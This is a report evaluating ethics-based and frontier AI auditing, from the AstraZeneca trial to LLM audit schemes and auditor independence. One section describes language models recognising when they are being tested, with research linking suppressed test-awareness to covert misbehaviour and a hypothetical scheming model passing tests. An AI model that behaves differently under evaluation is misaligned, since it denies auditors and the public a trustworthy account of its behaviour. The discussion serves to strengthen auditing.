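# Is ethics-based auditing an effective way to govern AI systems and large language models?

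## What ethics-based auditing is and what a trial at AstraZeneca showed

Ethics-based auditing (EBA) is a structured process that assesses whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The entity can be a person, a department, a company or a piece of software. In AI governance, it is usually an organisation that builds or uses AI systems. This organisation is called the auditee, and the baseline is the principles, standard or law against which auditors judge it. For example, a hospital group might publicly promise that its diagnostic software treats patients fairly, then bring in an auditor to check whether the conduct of its staff and the behaviour of its software are consistent with that promise.

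Accountants have long audited company books, and since the 1970s computer scientists have studied how to check that software meets set standards of function and reliability. The idea of auditing algorithms for ethical problems is newer, and a 2014 article by Christian Sandvig and colleagues did much to spread it. By 2019 more than 75 organisations had published ethics guidelines for AI. Most of the guidelines come down to five principles: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability (roughly, that people can understand how a system works and who answers for it). But the guidelines were voluntary, and companies had neither the incentives nor the tools to turn them into verifiable criteria.

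EBA was one proposal for closing that gap, and its fullest early defence came from Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*. The four authors, Jakob Mökander, Jessica Morley, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, worked at the Oxford Internet Institute. They had in mind any software that makes judgements about people with little human involvement, from simple decision trees to deep neural networks. (In 2023 Mökander, Floridi and others extended the approach to large language models with a three-layered scheme.)

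EBA requires a company to demonstrate that it keeps to its baseline, whereas a company can publish a code of conduct without showing that it follows it. EBA also differs from certification, which ends in an official document from a third party. An audit may contribute to a certificate, but a company can also audit itself for purely internal purposes. Mökander and colleagues distinguish EBA from a legal compliance audit by describing it as a "post-compliance" mechanism, concerned with what a company ought to do beyond what the law requires.

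Audits also differ in what the auditor examines and where the auditor comes from. A process audit examines procedures, documents and responsibilities without testing the AI system. A technical audit tests the system's outputs or examines its code, data or internals. In an internal audit, the auditor is a unit of the auditee that is separate from the team under review. In an external audit, the auditor comes from outside the auditee. An external audit is commissioned if the auditee has hired or admitted the auditor, and uncommissioned if auditors act on their own initiative, as journalists and academics sometimes do. Many sources call commissioned external audits "third-party".

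### The case for EBA, and what its authors concede

The 2021 paper does not set out its case as a single argument. Put in order, the case seems to need four premises:

1. Visibility: an audit brings into the open which values a system carries and who is responsible for them.
2. Testing: an auditor can check the auditee's claims against evidence.
3. Independence: the auditor stands outside the chain of command that produced the system.
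4. Consequence: the findings lead somewhere, to a changed system or to a penalty.

This arrangement is a reconstruction. The closest passage in the authors' own writing is in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, 2023), a doctoral thesis with the same main title as the paper. The passage gives three ideas behind EBA: that regular and transparent procedures contribute to good governance, that attention to design prevents harm, and that operational independence makes an evaluation more objective. The consequence premise comes from the 2021 paper's list of requirements for a good audit procedure.

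That list has seven criteria. A procedure should treat the software as part of its social setting (holistic), assign responsibilities and record decisions (traceable), help link unethical behaviour to proportionate sanctions (accountable), and align values with company policy and incentives (strategic). The auditor and auditee should work through the questions together (dialectic), and the procedure should be continuous and drive re-design. The paper describes these criteria as aspirational and says that any real procedure is unlikely to meet all seven at once.

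They are also frank about what stands in the way, and sort the constraints into four groups.

- Conceptual constraints come from the principles. The literature holds more than six definitions of fairness, some of them mutually exclusive, and an audit cannot settle which one a company ought to prefer. Indirect harms that build up over time are also hard to put a number on.
- Technical constraints come from the systems. Complex models are hard to interpret, developers who revise their software constantly outrun any fixed specification, and behaviour in a test may not predict behaviour in use.
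- Economic and social constraints come from people's incentives. Audits cost money, which weighs more on small firms. Auditees may cheat, as Volkswagen did when it installed software that manipulated exhaust gases during emissions tests. Industry can also use its inside knowledge to obtain weaker standards.
- Organisational and institutional constraints concern power and access. There is no settled answer to who audits whom. An auditor without data on, say, applicants' ethnicity cannot tell whether a system disadvantages one ethnic group. And a company can move to a country with looser rules.

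Mökander and colleagues' largest concession is that EBA, even where it is necessary, is "by no means sufficient". It gives managers information, but managers still decide what to do with it. They want society to resist any shift of ultimate responsibility from the courts to private firms. They also argue that regulators should keep the supreme power to sanction and should authorise independent agencies to carry out the audits.

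So the claim being tested, that EBA is useful alongside the law, is fairly modest. The 2021 paper could not establish even that, because it was based on a review of 122 articles and reports, along with existing frameworks and tools. Testing the claim required observing an audit.

### Fourteen weeks at AstraZeneca

Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, studied ethics-based auditing at AstraZeneca, a drug company with more than 76,000 employees. AstraZeneca uses AI to look for new medicines, read medical images and sort reports of side effects. In November 2020 its board published ethics principles: its data and AI systems should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. The company then wrote a compliance document and a playbook for developers, set up a board to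 review high-risk uses, and commissioned an audit for the last quarter of 2021.

The two researchers observed the company for 12 months. They joined weekly meetings, read working documents, sat in while the auditors questioned staff, and interviewed 18 people, some more than once. The auditor was a professional services firm that cannot be named because of a non-disclosure agreement, and AstraZeneca's internal audit function coordinated its work. The auditors reviewed the company's overall governance and then looked more closely at selected projects. In both parts they relied on interviews with decision-makers and on sample documents. They preferred open questions to a checklist, asking, for example, what evidence would show that a system was fair or robust. It was purely a process audit, with no review of source code, datasets or model outputs.

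The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, roughly one person's working year. Mökander counts the hours of both the auditors and AstraZeneca's staff in that figure, while *Challenges and best practices in corporate AI governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper, gives it for AstraZeneca's employees alone. Either way, the audit took less staff time than AstraZeneca's other work on AI governance, which occupied about four full-time staff during 2020 and 2021.

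One problem the audit revealed was that AstraZeneca had trouble saying what the principles applied to. One manager objected that the team did no AI, only large-scale analytics with statistical methods long standard in the industry. The company gave up on a strict definition and listed examples instead. The rules covered an automated test that assigned patients to different arms of a clinical trial, but not a statistical test run during ordinary data analysis. The list helped employees decide particular cases, but it was not an inventory of the company's AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to identify and select projects for closer review. This is a serious weakness in an audit because the business may not put forward the systems that most need scrutiny.

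Standards also varied across AstraZeneca's business areas, which run themselves and could each develop their own AI governance within the company's published principles. Staff in research and development, many of whom work with patients or patient data, tended to see risk as risk to patients, while commercial staff usually understood it in financial or contractual terms. Mökander and Floridi suggest checking compliance with rules the same way everywhere, but letting open-ended risk reviews follow each area's own understanding of risk. That seems sensible, although it leaves an overall verdict on the company hard to interpret, since "high risk" may mean different things in a laboratory and a sales office.

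Systems bought from suppliers were even harder to audit. The compliance document called for robust, inclusive datasets, and the auditors asked how teams had collected and cleaned theirs. For software from outside vendors, neither the auditors nor AstraZeneca could fully see the training data. One employee had asked an external partner for access to the data but did not get it. The researchers point out that if in-house systems face stricter checks than purchased ones, managers have an incentive to outsource sensitive projects. They recommend writing the ethical criteria into procurement.

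The most encouraging finding was that, in the months before the auditors arrived, the prospect of an audit motivated managers to talk to their teams about the principles and gave business areas a reason to build procedures for showing that they followed them. Some interviewees worried that preparing for the audit was distracting people from its purpose. Some parts of the organisation still had not heard of the compliance document while the audit was under way.

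The trial is decent evidence for the visibility premise, but the audit was intended for internal decision-makers. It showed people inside AstraZeneca an unclear scope, conflicting ideas of risk and a blind spot about suppliers. According to Mökander, the auditor treated its procedure as a trade secret and never published it. Outsiders could read the principles, and later the researchers' account, but they could not check how the auditor had reached its conclusions.

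The study does not show whether any AI system became fairer, safer or easier to explain. The auditors tested no model, and the researchers chose to describe the challenges of auditing rather than measure its effects on the behaviour of AI systems. Even the organisational changes are hard to credit to the audit alone, because there was no comparison company and AstraZeneca introduced its playbook, its review board and its audit within about a year of each other. Mökander and Floridi accept that an audit with no technical element cannot verify claims about the effects that self-learning systems may have over time. One employee complained of not seeing what a discussion of basic assumptions and complete documentation had to do with AI.

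AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, which the university administered, and three of the companion paper's five authors were AstraZeneca employees. Both papers disclose this. Several of the findings are unflattering to the company, which is somewhat reassuring, but people with a stake in the exercise judged that it gave AstraZeneca "valuable feedback".

### What other organisations report

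One company's experience might be unusual. For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) interviewed 34 auditors from 23 organisations in seven countries. The interviews took place from April to August 2022, before the EU adopted its AI Act, and the auditors worked almost entirely for private companies. Some did process audits, some did technical audits and some did both.

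The auditors' answers suggest that the lack of outcome data at AstraZeneca was typical of the field. Very few had specific criteria for a successful audit, and several were surprised by the question. Some pointed to a finished report or a change in the client's culture. Others had numbers. One described removing 20 input features from a client's model and adjusting its settings, after which the model treated different groups much less unequally. The AstraZeneca study could not detect this kind of effect. However, this is the auditor's own account, and there was no follow-up to show whether the improvement lasted. Another auditor said follow-up is difficult because several of the systems the firm had audited were no longer in use.

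The interviews also showed that nearly every audit produced a report, but almost entirely for internal readers. Auditors spent most of their time with technical and governance staff and rarely sought out members of the public. They concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, the principles easiest to address by technical means, and neglected the rest. Many clients could not say where their data came from or which models used it. Schiff and colleagues attribute these problems to the profession's youth and think it is too early to speak of failure. That is a fair description of 2022, but it means the case for EBA then depended on how the profession might develop.

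*Improvising Accountability* (Gagua, 2025) describes a Dutch regulatory agency that had no such process while developing AI to help choose whom to inspect. In a year and a half of fieldwork, Gagua found staff unsure who owned data, outputs and documentation. A manager recalled, "We thought legal was handling the risk documentation, but they assumed we had it." Even an audit that only checked who was responsible would have caught that. Gagua, however, sees resilience in how staff improvised, writing their own guidelines and adjusting them as they went, and does not think more formal procedure would automatically improve on it. The findings are preliminary and come from one agency.

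Together, these studies make it plausible that an audit helps an organisation understand its own practices. Checkpoint eLearning's *Why Good AI Principles Don’t Always Change Behaviour* (2026), a notice about interview research by the Institute of Business Ethics and the firm Acteon, suggests that this has some value because a company can fail to see the gap between its AI principles and its employees' behaviour.

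### A company that sets itself an easy test

The oldest complaint against AI ethics programmes is that companies use them for ethics-washing, which means using ethical principles or claims to look responsible or to put off regulation. Ben Wagner made this charge in his 2018 essay "Ethics as an Escape from Regulation". In 2020, Elettra Bietti also criticised companies that use the language of ethics to support self-regulation, but she defended moral philosophy against critics who would reject it along with corporate public relations. Luke Munn has applied a similar criticism to soft governance in general. According to Mökander, Munn argues that such mechanisms lack enforcement power and that private firms adopt them to avoid or delay enforceable laws.

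Mökander and colleagues recognized this problem and distinguished several forms of it. A company engages in "ethics shopping" when it picks principles from different sources to justify what it already does. "Ethics bluewashing" is making unsubstantiated claims to look more ethical than one is, and "ethics lobbying" is using ethics to delay or avoid necessary legislation. They argue that EBA makes the first two harder because it requires a company to state its principles clearly and publicly, which exposes its practices to more scrutiny, and because it checks the company's claims.

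The reply works against false claims, provided the auditor actually tests them. A company that claims to have an unbiased hiring tool risks being proved wrong if a competent auditor will measure the bias.

A harder case is an honest company that passes its audit by adopting undemanding principles and following them. Suppose a lender receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups, and that 60 people in one group and 30 in the other would repay. Its software is perfectly accurate and approves exactly those 90. The software fully meets one definition of fairness, equality of opportunity, which requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. But it falls far short of another, demographic parity, which requires that the same share of each group gets a loan, because it approves 60 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other. Both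 definitions have serious defenders, so a lender that looks at its results before choosing one can be sure of passing, and the auditor can truthfully report that it passed.

*Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which presents a tool for measuring bias in language models, warns that companies interested in surface compliance might audit only the metrics on which they do well. Weak wording can also make a commitment easy to keep. One of AstraZeneca's commitments reads "We endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets", which a company could keep by trying, even if its datasets fell short. There is no sign that AstraZeneca chose the verb for that reason. Vague principles cause trouble even when everybody is honest because, as *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) observes, a company and its external auditor may read the same principle differently.

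The 2021 paper requires the baseline to be "coherent and justifiable", and argues that which definition of fairness a company applies matters less than whether it communicates the choice openly and justifies it in public. For the lender, that would mean publishing the definition, the reasons for it and preferably the result under the rival definition. Rejected applicants, journalists and legislators could then challenge the choice, which is a real improvement on a company keeping its criteria to itself.

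But that reply depends on public argument, for which the audit only supplies information. Nothing in this definition of EBA obliges an auditor to fail a company for having a weak baseline. And the public often doesn't get the information. AstraZeneca's auditor kept its procedure secret, and the auditors whom Schiff and colleagues interviewed wrote almost entirely for their clients. When the public sees the principles and perhaps the news that an audit took place, but not the criteria or findings, a pass against easy principles looks much the same as a pass against hard ones. In the thesis, Mökander came to a similar worry, that well-meaning researchers had overstated the merits of EBA and might lend unjustified legitimacy to procedures that give a false sense of security.

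One solution is for a regulator or an industry body, rather than the auditee, to choose the baseline. The 2021 paper mentions the European Commission expert group's guidelines and the OECD's recommendation on AI as possible baselines, and the regulator or industry body could require one of them and define its vague terms. The lender would then have to meet a definition of fairness that it did not choose. However, companies would lose some of the flexibility that attracted them to EBA, and the more binding the outside baseline became, the more EBA would resemble the legal compliance audit from which the paper distinguishes it.

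## Auditing a language model's maker, the model and its applications

A baseline is of little use unless an auditor can check whether the auditee meets it. The auditors at AstraZeneca relied on interviews and documents. Checking is harder still with large language models, which are software trained on a huge amount of text to predict how a passage continues. The same model can draft a contract, write code or summarise a medical record.

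Most older audit procedures are designed for systems with one purpose. An auditor of software that looks for fractures in X-rays, for example, can consult the rules for medical devices, test the software on X-rays with known diagnoses, and track what happens to patients. A language model has many uses, so no one set of sector rules or test cases covers them all. Some of its abilities surprise even its makers. One company trains the model, and many others adapt it for purposes the first may never hear about. When something goes wrong, the company that trained the model and the company that adapted it can each blame the other.

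In *Auditing Large Language Models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) propose three audits. A governance audit examines the company that builds the model, a model audit examines the model before release, and an application audit examines a product built on it. The paper recommends outside auditors for all three, because managers can ignore an internal unit whose findings threaten the business. It also calls for the model's maker to cooperate, since outsiders lack its access and know-how. Because few standards for language models existed in 2023, the paper recommends that auditors check compliance and also ask open-ended questions to find risks.

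### One hiring assistant, three audits

Suppose a software firm builds a hiring assistant on another company's language model. Recruiters upload CVs, and the assistant summarises and ranks the applicants.

In the governance audit, the auditor reviews how the model's maker manages risk, checks that it has recorded its design choices, training data and tests, and maps who is responsible for what. For the hiring assistant, it matters whether the maker lists screening job applicants as an intended or a forbidden use, and who handles customer complaints. The auditor needs access to premises, staff, internal documents and training data. The paper calls this level of access "white-box", but the term more often means, and means in this report, that an auditor can examine a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and internal workings. The full report goes to the maker's managers and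 directors and usually stays private, though regulators and firms that build on the model may receive selected parts.

In the model audit, the auditor tests at least four properties: performance, robustness (how the model copes with unexpected input), information security (how hard it is to extract personal data from the training text) and truthfulness. The auditor also looks for gaps and biases in the training data. For this work, the auditor needs the same access to the model as its developers have, including the power to change its parameters, but doesn't need access to the company's internal processes. If the auditor finds that the model makes more mistakes with non-standard English, the maker can use the report to retrain the model, and the firm behind the hiring assistant can use a published summary to design around the weakness. But the model auditor cannot say much about whether the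 model discriminates against applicants, because what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the setting and the country.

That question belongs to the application audit, which has two parts. In the functionality audit, the auditor checks that ranking applicants by software is legal, that the maker permits it, and that the firm has allowed for the problem with non-standard English. In the impact audit, the auditor looks at outcomes rather than design. Before launch, the auditor might submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. After launch, someone has to keep monitoring the rankings, because real applicants will differ from test cases in ways nobody foresaw. Mökander and colleagues think public documents and black-box access, in which the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs, are typically enough here. They want at least a summary of the results published.

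If monitoring shows that the assistant ranks people with career breaks too low, the logs should go to the maker, which can retrain the model and revise its published description. The next governance audit checks that the maker has a working procedure for receiving and acting on such logs. Without these links, three auditors could each approve their own part while a weakness that one of them had documented kept harming applicants.

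The division of labour is sensible, but it could miss problems in the hiring assistant. The proposal would make governance and model audits obligatory for every maker and use application audits "more selectively", even though it treats discrimination as a risk best caught at the application level. It also leaves the software firm's own procedures unaudited, on the grounds that too many such firms exist. A biased hiring tool could therefore reach the market even if the model it uses had been thoroughly audited.

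The scheme is based on a review of 126 documents and more than 20 interviews, not on a trial. Published responses appear to be few and mostly favorable. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (2024), a follow-up by the scheme's proponents, extends it to generative AI in general. *Navigating LLM Ethics* (2024), a review of research in the field, supports the call for continuous auditing but concludes that audits are probably rarer than they should be because of the resources and expertise they require. This is a difficulty for the scheme because its three audits depend on one another.

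### What a test score establishes

Model audits involve measuring qualities such as truthfulness with numbers. Construct validity is the extent to which a number measures what it is supposed to measure, and Mökander and colleagues treat it as one of the main limits of their scheme.

One of the tools they suggest is TruthfulQA, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) with 817 questions from 38 fields, including health care and politics. A model that scores 90 per cent has given acceptable answers to about 735 of them. This is some evidence that the model does not repeat common falsehoods, but very little that it will describe an applicant's employment history correctly. The TruthfulQA paper warns that a strong score does not carry over to specialised fields. Even the fields it covers have an average of only about 21 questions each. The questions have also been public since 2021, so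 a model may have seen them in training.

Fairness scores also depend on which definition of fairness is used, as with the lender. Benchmarks such as StereoSet measure whether a model reproduces stereotypes about social groups. A model could do well on them and still rank one group's CVs too low, because ranking CVs is a different task.

The paper responds pragmatically that philosophers disagree about what truth is, but courts use workable definitions every day to settle disputes about true and false statements, and urgent social problems cannot wait for philosophers to agree. It argues that some measures are better than others, and that auditors should use the best available while researchers improve them. It also acknowledges that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

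The pragmatic reply is partly right, because without any measurement makers could describe their models as they please. But a benchmark applies one fixed definition to every model, whereas a court hears both sides about a particular statement and gives reasons that a higher court can review. The reply therefore supports narrow claims, such as "this model gave fewer false answers than its predecessor on these questions", but gives little support to a general verdict that a model is truthful or fair.

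### Models that recognise a test

All this assumes that a model behaves in a test roughly as it does in ordinary use. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published test results for Claude Opus 4.6 that cast serious doubt on this assumption. It had given early versions to Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for signs of unintended and harmful aims. Apollo found no flagrant problems, but it declined to give a formal assessment because the output so often included statements that the model was being tested. Apollo did not regard the results as evidence either way.

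The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the same model for three working days and found no attempts to sabotage safety research. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3 per cent of interactions, compared with 11.0 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, although it was better at recognising tests. When the institute asked the models which of two conversations was a test, Opus 4.6 was right 80 per cent of the time and Opus 4.5 72 per cent. Anthropic still noted "concerning hints" of test recognition in the later Opus 4.8.

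Research on model internals also suggests that a model's failure to mention a test is poor evidence that it hasn't recognised one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models with public weights, using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. At the best layer of each model, the probe scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's readings barely correlated with what the models wrote. The probe may partly be detecting differences in style between test questions and everyday chat, so its score does not directly measure how often the models recognised tests.

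It is less settled whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested led to more covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning led to less. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) lists similar findings, but also a study of open-weight reasoning models in which the same kind of intervention had small effects at most. The rates at which models recognise tests are also uncertain. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that changing which model had written the "ordinary" conversations used for comparison could change how models ranked.

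An auditor's identity may matter too. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues note in *user awareness in frontier models* that some software puts the user's e-mail address in the text a model receives. They found that models can behave differently when the user appears to be a known AI researcher. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the effects were small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person.

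Vishwarupe and colleagues show what is at stake with simple arithmetic. They define the Evaluation Differential as the rate of a behaviour under test-like conditions minus its rate under conditions like ordinary use:

Evaluation Differential = rate in tests − rate in use

Suppose a hypothetical model schemes in 5 per cent of tests and the safety limit is 10 per cent, so it appears to pass. If other evidence puts the differential (the rate in tests minus the rate in use) at −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5 − (−20) = 25 per cent, well over the limit. The paper also proves that averaging more results cannot reveal the differential. Over an equal mix of test-like settings and ordinary use, a model that always behaves well in the first and never in the second has the same average as a model that behaves well half the time in both.

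A pre-release audit can establish that a model is able to write working attack code if the auditor sees it do so. A finding that the model rarely misbehaves is much weaker, because it may hold only under test conditions. Before release there is no ordinary use to compare with, so the auditor has to build a convincing imitation of it. Where that is impossible, Vishwarupe and colleagues would label the safety claim "undetermined".

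This strengthens the case for monitoring after release, which the 2023 scheme places in its application layer. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must find ways to sample a model without it detecting them. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research group Transluce and worked on the user-awareness study, objected that sampling ordinary interactions does not help anyone anticipate new problems. Both seem right, so an auditor needs artificial tests for dangers that have not yet appeared and real usage data to check whether the tests were realistic.

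### How much an auditor needs to see

Another response is to look inside the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest case for this before most of the evidence on test recognition existed. Its main argument is that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out, because there are far too many possible inputs. Black-box results also depend on which questions the auditor thinks to ask, and a developer who knows the questions can adjust the model's answers without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter added to it. Asking language models to explain their answers does not help much, since their explanations often do not match how they reached those answers.

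White-box access adds three kinds of test:

- **Stronger attacks.** The auditor can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure, instead of searching by trial and error. Some of the inputs found this way look like gibberish, and a human tester would be unlikely to think of them.
- **Interpretability.** The auditor can study what the model represents internally. If a classifier reading the hiring assistant's internal activity could not tell men's CVs from women's, that would be better evidence against sex discrimination than a batch of matched CVs. (Casper and colleagues' own example is a model that may flatter users by echoing their politics.)
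- **Fine-tuning.** The auditor can train the model a little further to see whether dangerous abilities lie dormant. Researchers have almost entirely undone some models' safety training with a small number of harmful examples.

Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results. For instance, an auditor who knows that a company collected training feedback from an unrepresentative group knows which biases to look for.

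*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system, works whatever the system's design, and carries less risk than deeper access. This is a good reason never to accept an audit based on documents alone. But the paper also describes black-box results as "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", which is hard to defend given the evidence from 2026. White-box methods have limits too. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability is immature, and Heidari's probes only weakly matched the models' own statements, which shows how uncertain a reading of a model's internals can be.

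Companies object that outside access could leak trade secrets, or leak the model to people who would misuse it. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, but they take the danger of leaks seriously and propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. A company can let auditors run white-box procedures on its servers without letting them copy the weights. It can admit them to secure rooms on its premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. It can also bind them with confidentiality agreements and penalties, as financial auditors already accept.

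These measures would bring the risk closer to the one companies already take with employees, who sometimes leave for competitors. But some combinations of internal data would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and designing an interface that is both flexible and secure was still an open problem in 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic and the UK institute had tried out an arrangement that protects both sides' information, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

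A company can also use confidentiality to control what the public learns. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish. Krywko reports that Anthropic could redact proprietary or security-sensitive material but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redaction to become "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Chiodo added that documents alone are no use to an auditor, who mainly needs access to people.

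### Frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) gives the most detailed plan for combining these kinds of access. Its more than 40 authors include Casper and staff of evaluators such as Apollo Research and METR, whose field would grow if companies took the advice. The paper defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available, and concentrates on companies that keep their model weights private.

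They argue for outside audits on the grounds that a company's own safety staff are prone to groupthink and face pressure to approve a release on schedule. Auditors who work with several companies can also spread good practice among them. Their best evidence is that government institutes in Britain and the United States, testing models before release, have found safety problems that developers then fixed. This directly supports the premise that outsiders can test for something that matters and that the system will change as a result.

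Those cases are not typical. Brundage and colleagues reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only black-box access, often no more than an ordinary customer gets. Assessments were one-off, and companies often updated their systems without inviting the evaluators back. Evaluators concentrated on models and paid little attention to how companies made decisions. Published accounts often left out the methods and sometimes the evaluator's name.

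The authors cite the three-layered scheme among the work they build on, but they make the whole company the main object of the audit. They warn that an auditor can be right about one component and wrong about the company. A company may have a well-behaved public model and a riskier internal one, and changing a filter or adding a tool can make earlier results obsolete. Good security on the public product does not help if thieves can reach the stored weights. The authors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit has ruled out. The dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026, and the last two assume large investments soon.

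| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Abilities that take great skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | Part of the model's internals; unredacted safety documents; decision records; interviews across departments | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
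| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring tools or hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

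Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. The levels would make it harder to pass off a brief test as a thorough one. The UK institute's three days with Opus 4.6, for example, were far shorter than even a typical AAL-1 audit.

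A frontier AI audit differs from an ethics-based audit because it checks a company against its own safety and security claims and policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice, rather than against principles such as justice or autonomy. It covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour that could cause large-scale harm, information security failures, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Fairness to job applicants is not one of them. The audit would not cover the firm that sells the hiring assistant, because Brundage and colleagues deal with companies that develop frontier models, not those that only build products on them. They accept that such products would need separate checks designed for their sector.

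## Who carries out the audit, who pays and who checks the auditor

Access is of little use if an auditor has reasons to overlook faults or is not free to report them. The case for EBA therefore needs its third premise, that the auditor is outside the chain of command that produced the system. An internal audit unit, a hired consultancy and a newspaper can all claim to be outside it, but they differ widely in what they can see, whom they can risk offending and what they can publish.

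Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) make the most direct comparison in *Who Audits the Auditors?* They identified 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to AI auditing, interviewed leading figures and sent a questionnaire. Of the 152 who replied, 56 had taken part in an audit. No internal auditor reported lacking the access they needed to data or technical parts of the system, while 58 per cent of commissioned external auditors and 50 per cent of uncommissioned ones did. But half of the uncommissioned auditors always disclosed their results, which internal and commissioned auditors often could not do. These percentages come from very small groups (12 internal, 16 commissioned and 11 uncommissioned auditors), and most respondents were American, so only the broad pattern deserves much trust.

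### What a company can find in its own products

The main argument for internal auditing is that internal auditors can have full access to a system before its release. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for using that access, called SMACTR after its five stages. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google. The procedure is a form of EBA because the baseline is the company's own declared AI principles. The paper illustrates it with an invented consultancy that is building a smile detector to trigger the camera in photo booths.

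1. Scoping. The auditors confirm what the product is for and which principles apply to it. They write an ethical review and an assessment of the product's likely social effects, and hardly touch the system itself.
2. Mapping. They record who built which part and interview the engineers. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering for listing foreseeable failures and deciding which matter most. One failure on the photo booth's list is that it will serve autistic people badly, along with people from cultures where nobody smiles for a formal picture.
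3. Artifact collection. They gather the records that developers should have kept. These include a model card, which gives the model's intended uses and its performance for different groups, and a datasheet, which describes the training data. The smile detector's datasheet reveals that about 78 per cent of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under.
4. Testing. They try inputs designed to provoke the failures on the list, then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. The detector turns out to work worse for groups that are scarce in the training data.
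5. Reflection. They compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs with the engineers, such as retraining the model on more varied faces or letting customers switch the automatic trigger on for themselves. They file all the documents so that somebody can later reconstruct the decisions.

A second hypothetical client wants software to screen for child abuse. A false alarm could break up a family and a missed case could leave a child dead, so the consultancy might cancel the project at the end of the reflection stage.

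An outside auditor testing the finished photo booth could discover that it fails some customers, but only after they had used it. The auditor would also struggle to trace the fault to the training data. Internal reviews sometimes stop a product. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after its own staff found that it discriminated against women, and the case became public in 2018.

The SMACTR paper describes how an internal audit could run, but both of its cases are fictional, so it offers no evidence about how often such an audit would succeed. It sets no threshold for how close a model's error rates must be across groups, and it lets companies decide which systems to audit. It acknowledges that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and treats their work as one part of a wider system of checks.

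*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) recounts how Google dismissed members of its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. They included Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who both co-wrote the SMACTR paper, though Google maintains that Gebru resigned. Inioluwa Deborah Raji is the first author of both papers, and the second objects only to relying solely on internal auditing.

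Its other main objection is that internal auditors base their questions on the company's principles, its customers and its regulators. A firm that sells prediction software to the police will naturally ask whether it works for police officers, but people in the areas they patrol may have different concerns. Even an honest internal auditor with complete access could miss those concerns entirely.

### Auditors whom nobody hired

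Auditors whom nobody has commissioned choose their own questions, and one such audit has an unusually good follow-up. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether a face is male or female. They used a set of pictures balanced by sex and skin tone, and only the access that any software developer could buy. They sent the companies their findings in December 2017 and published them two months later as *Gender Shades*, which named IBM, Microsoft and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii.

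Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The gap in the table is the highest group error rate minus the lowest, in percentage points.

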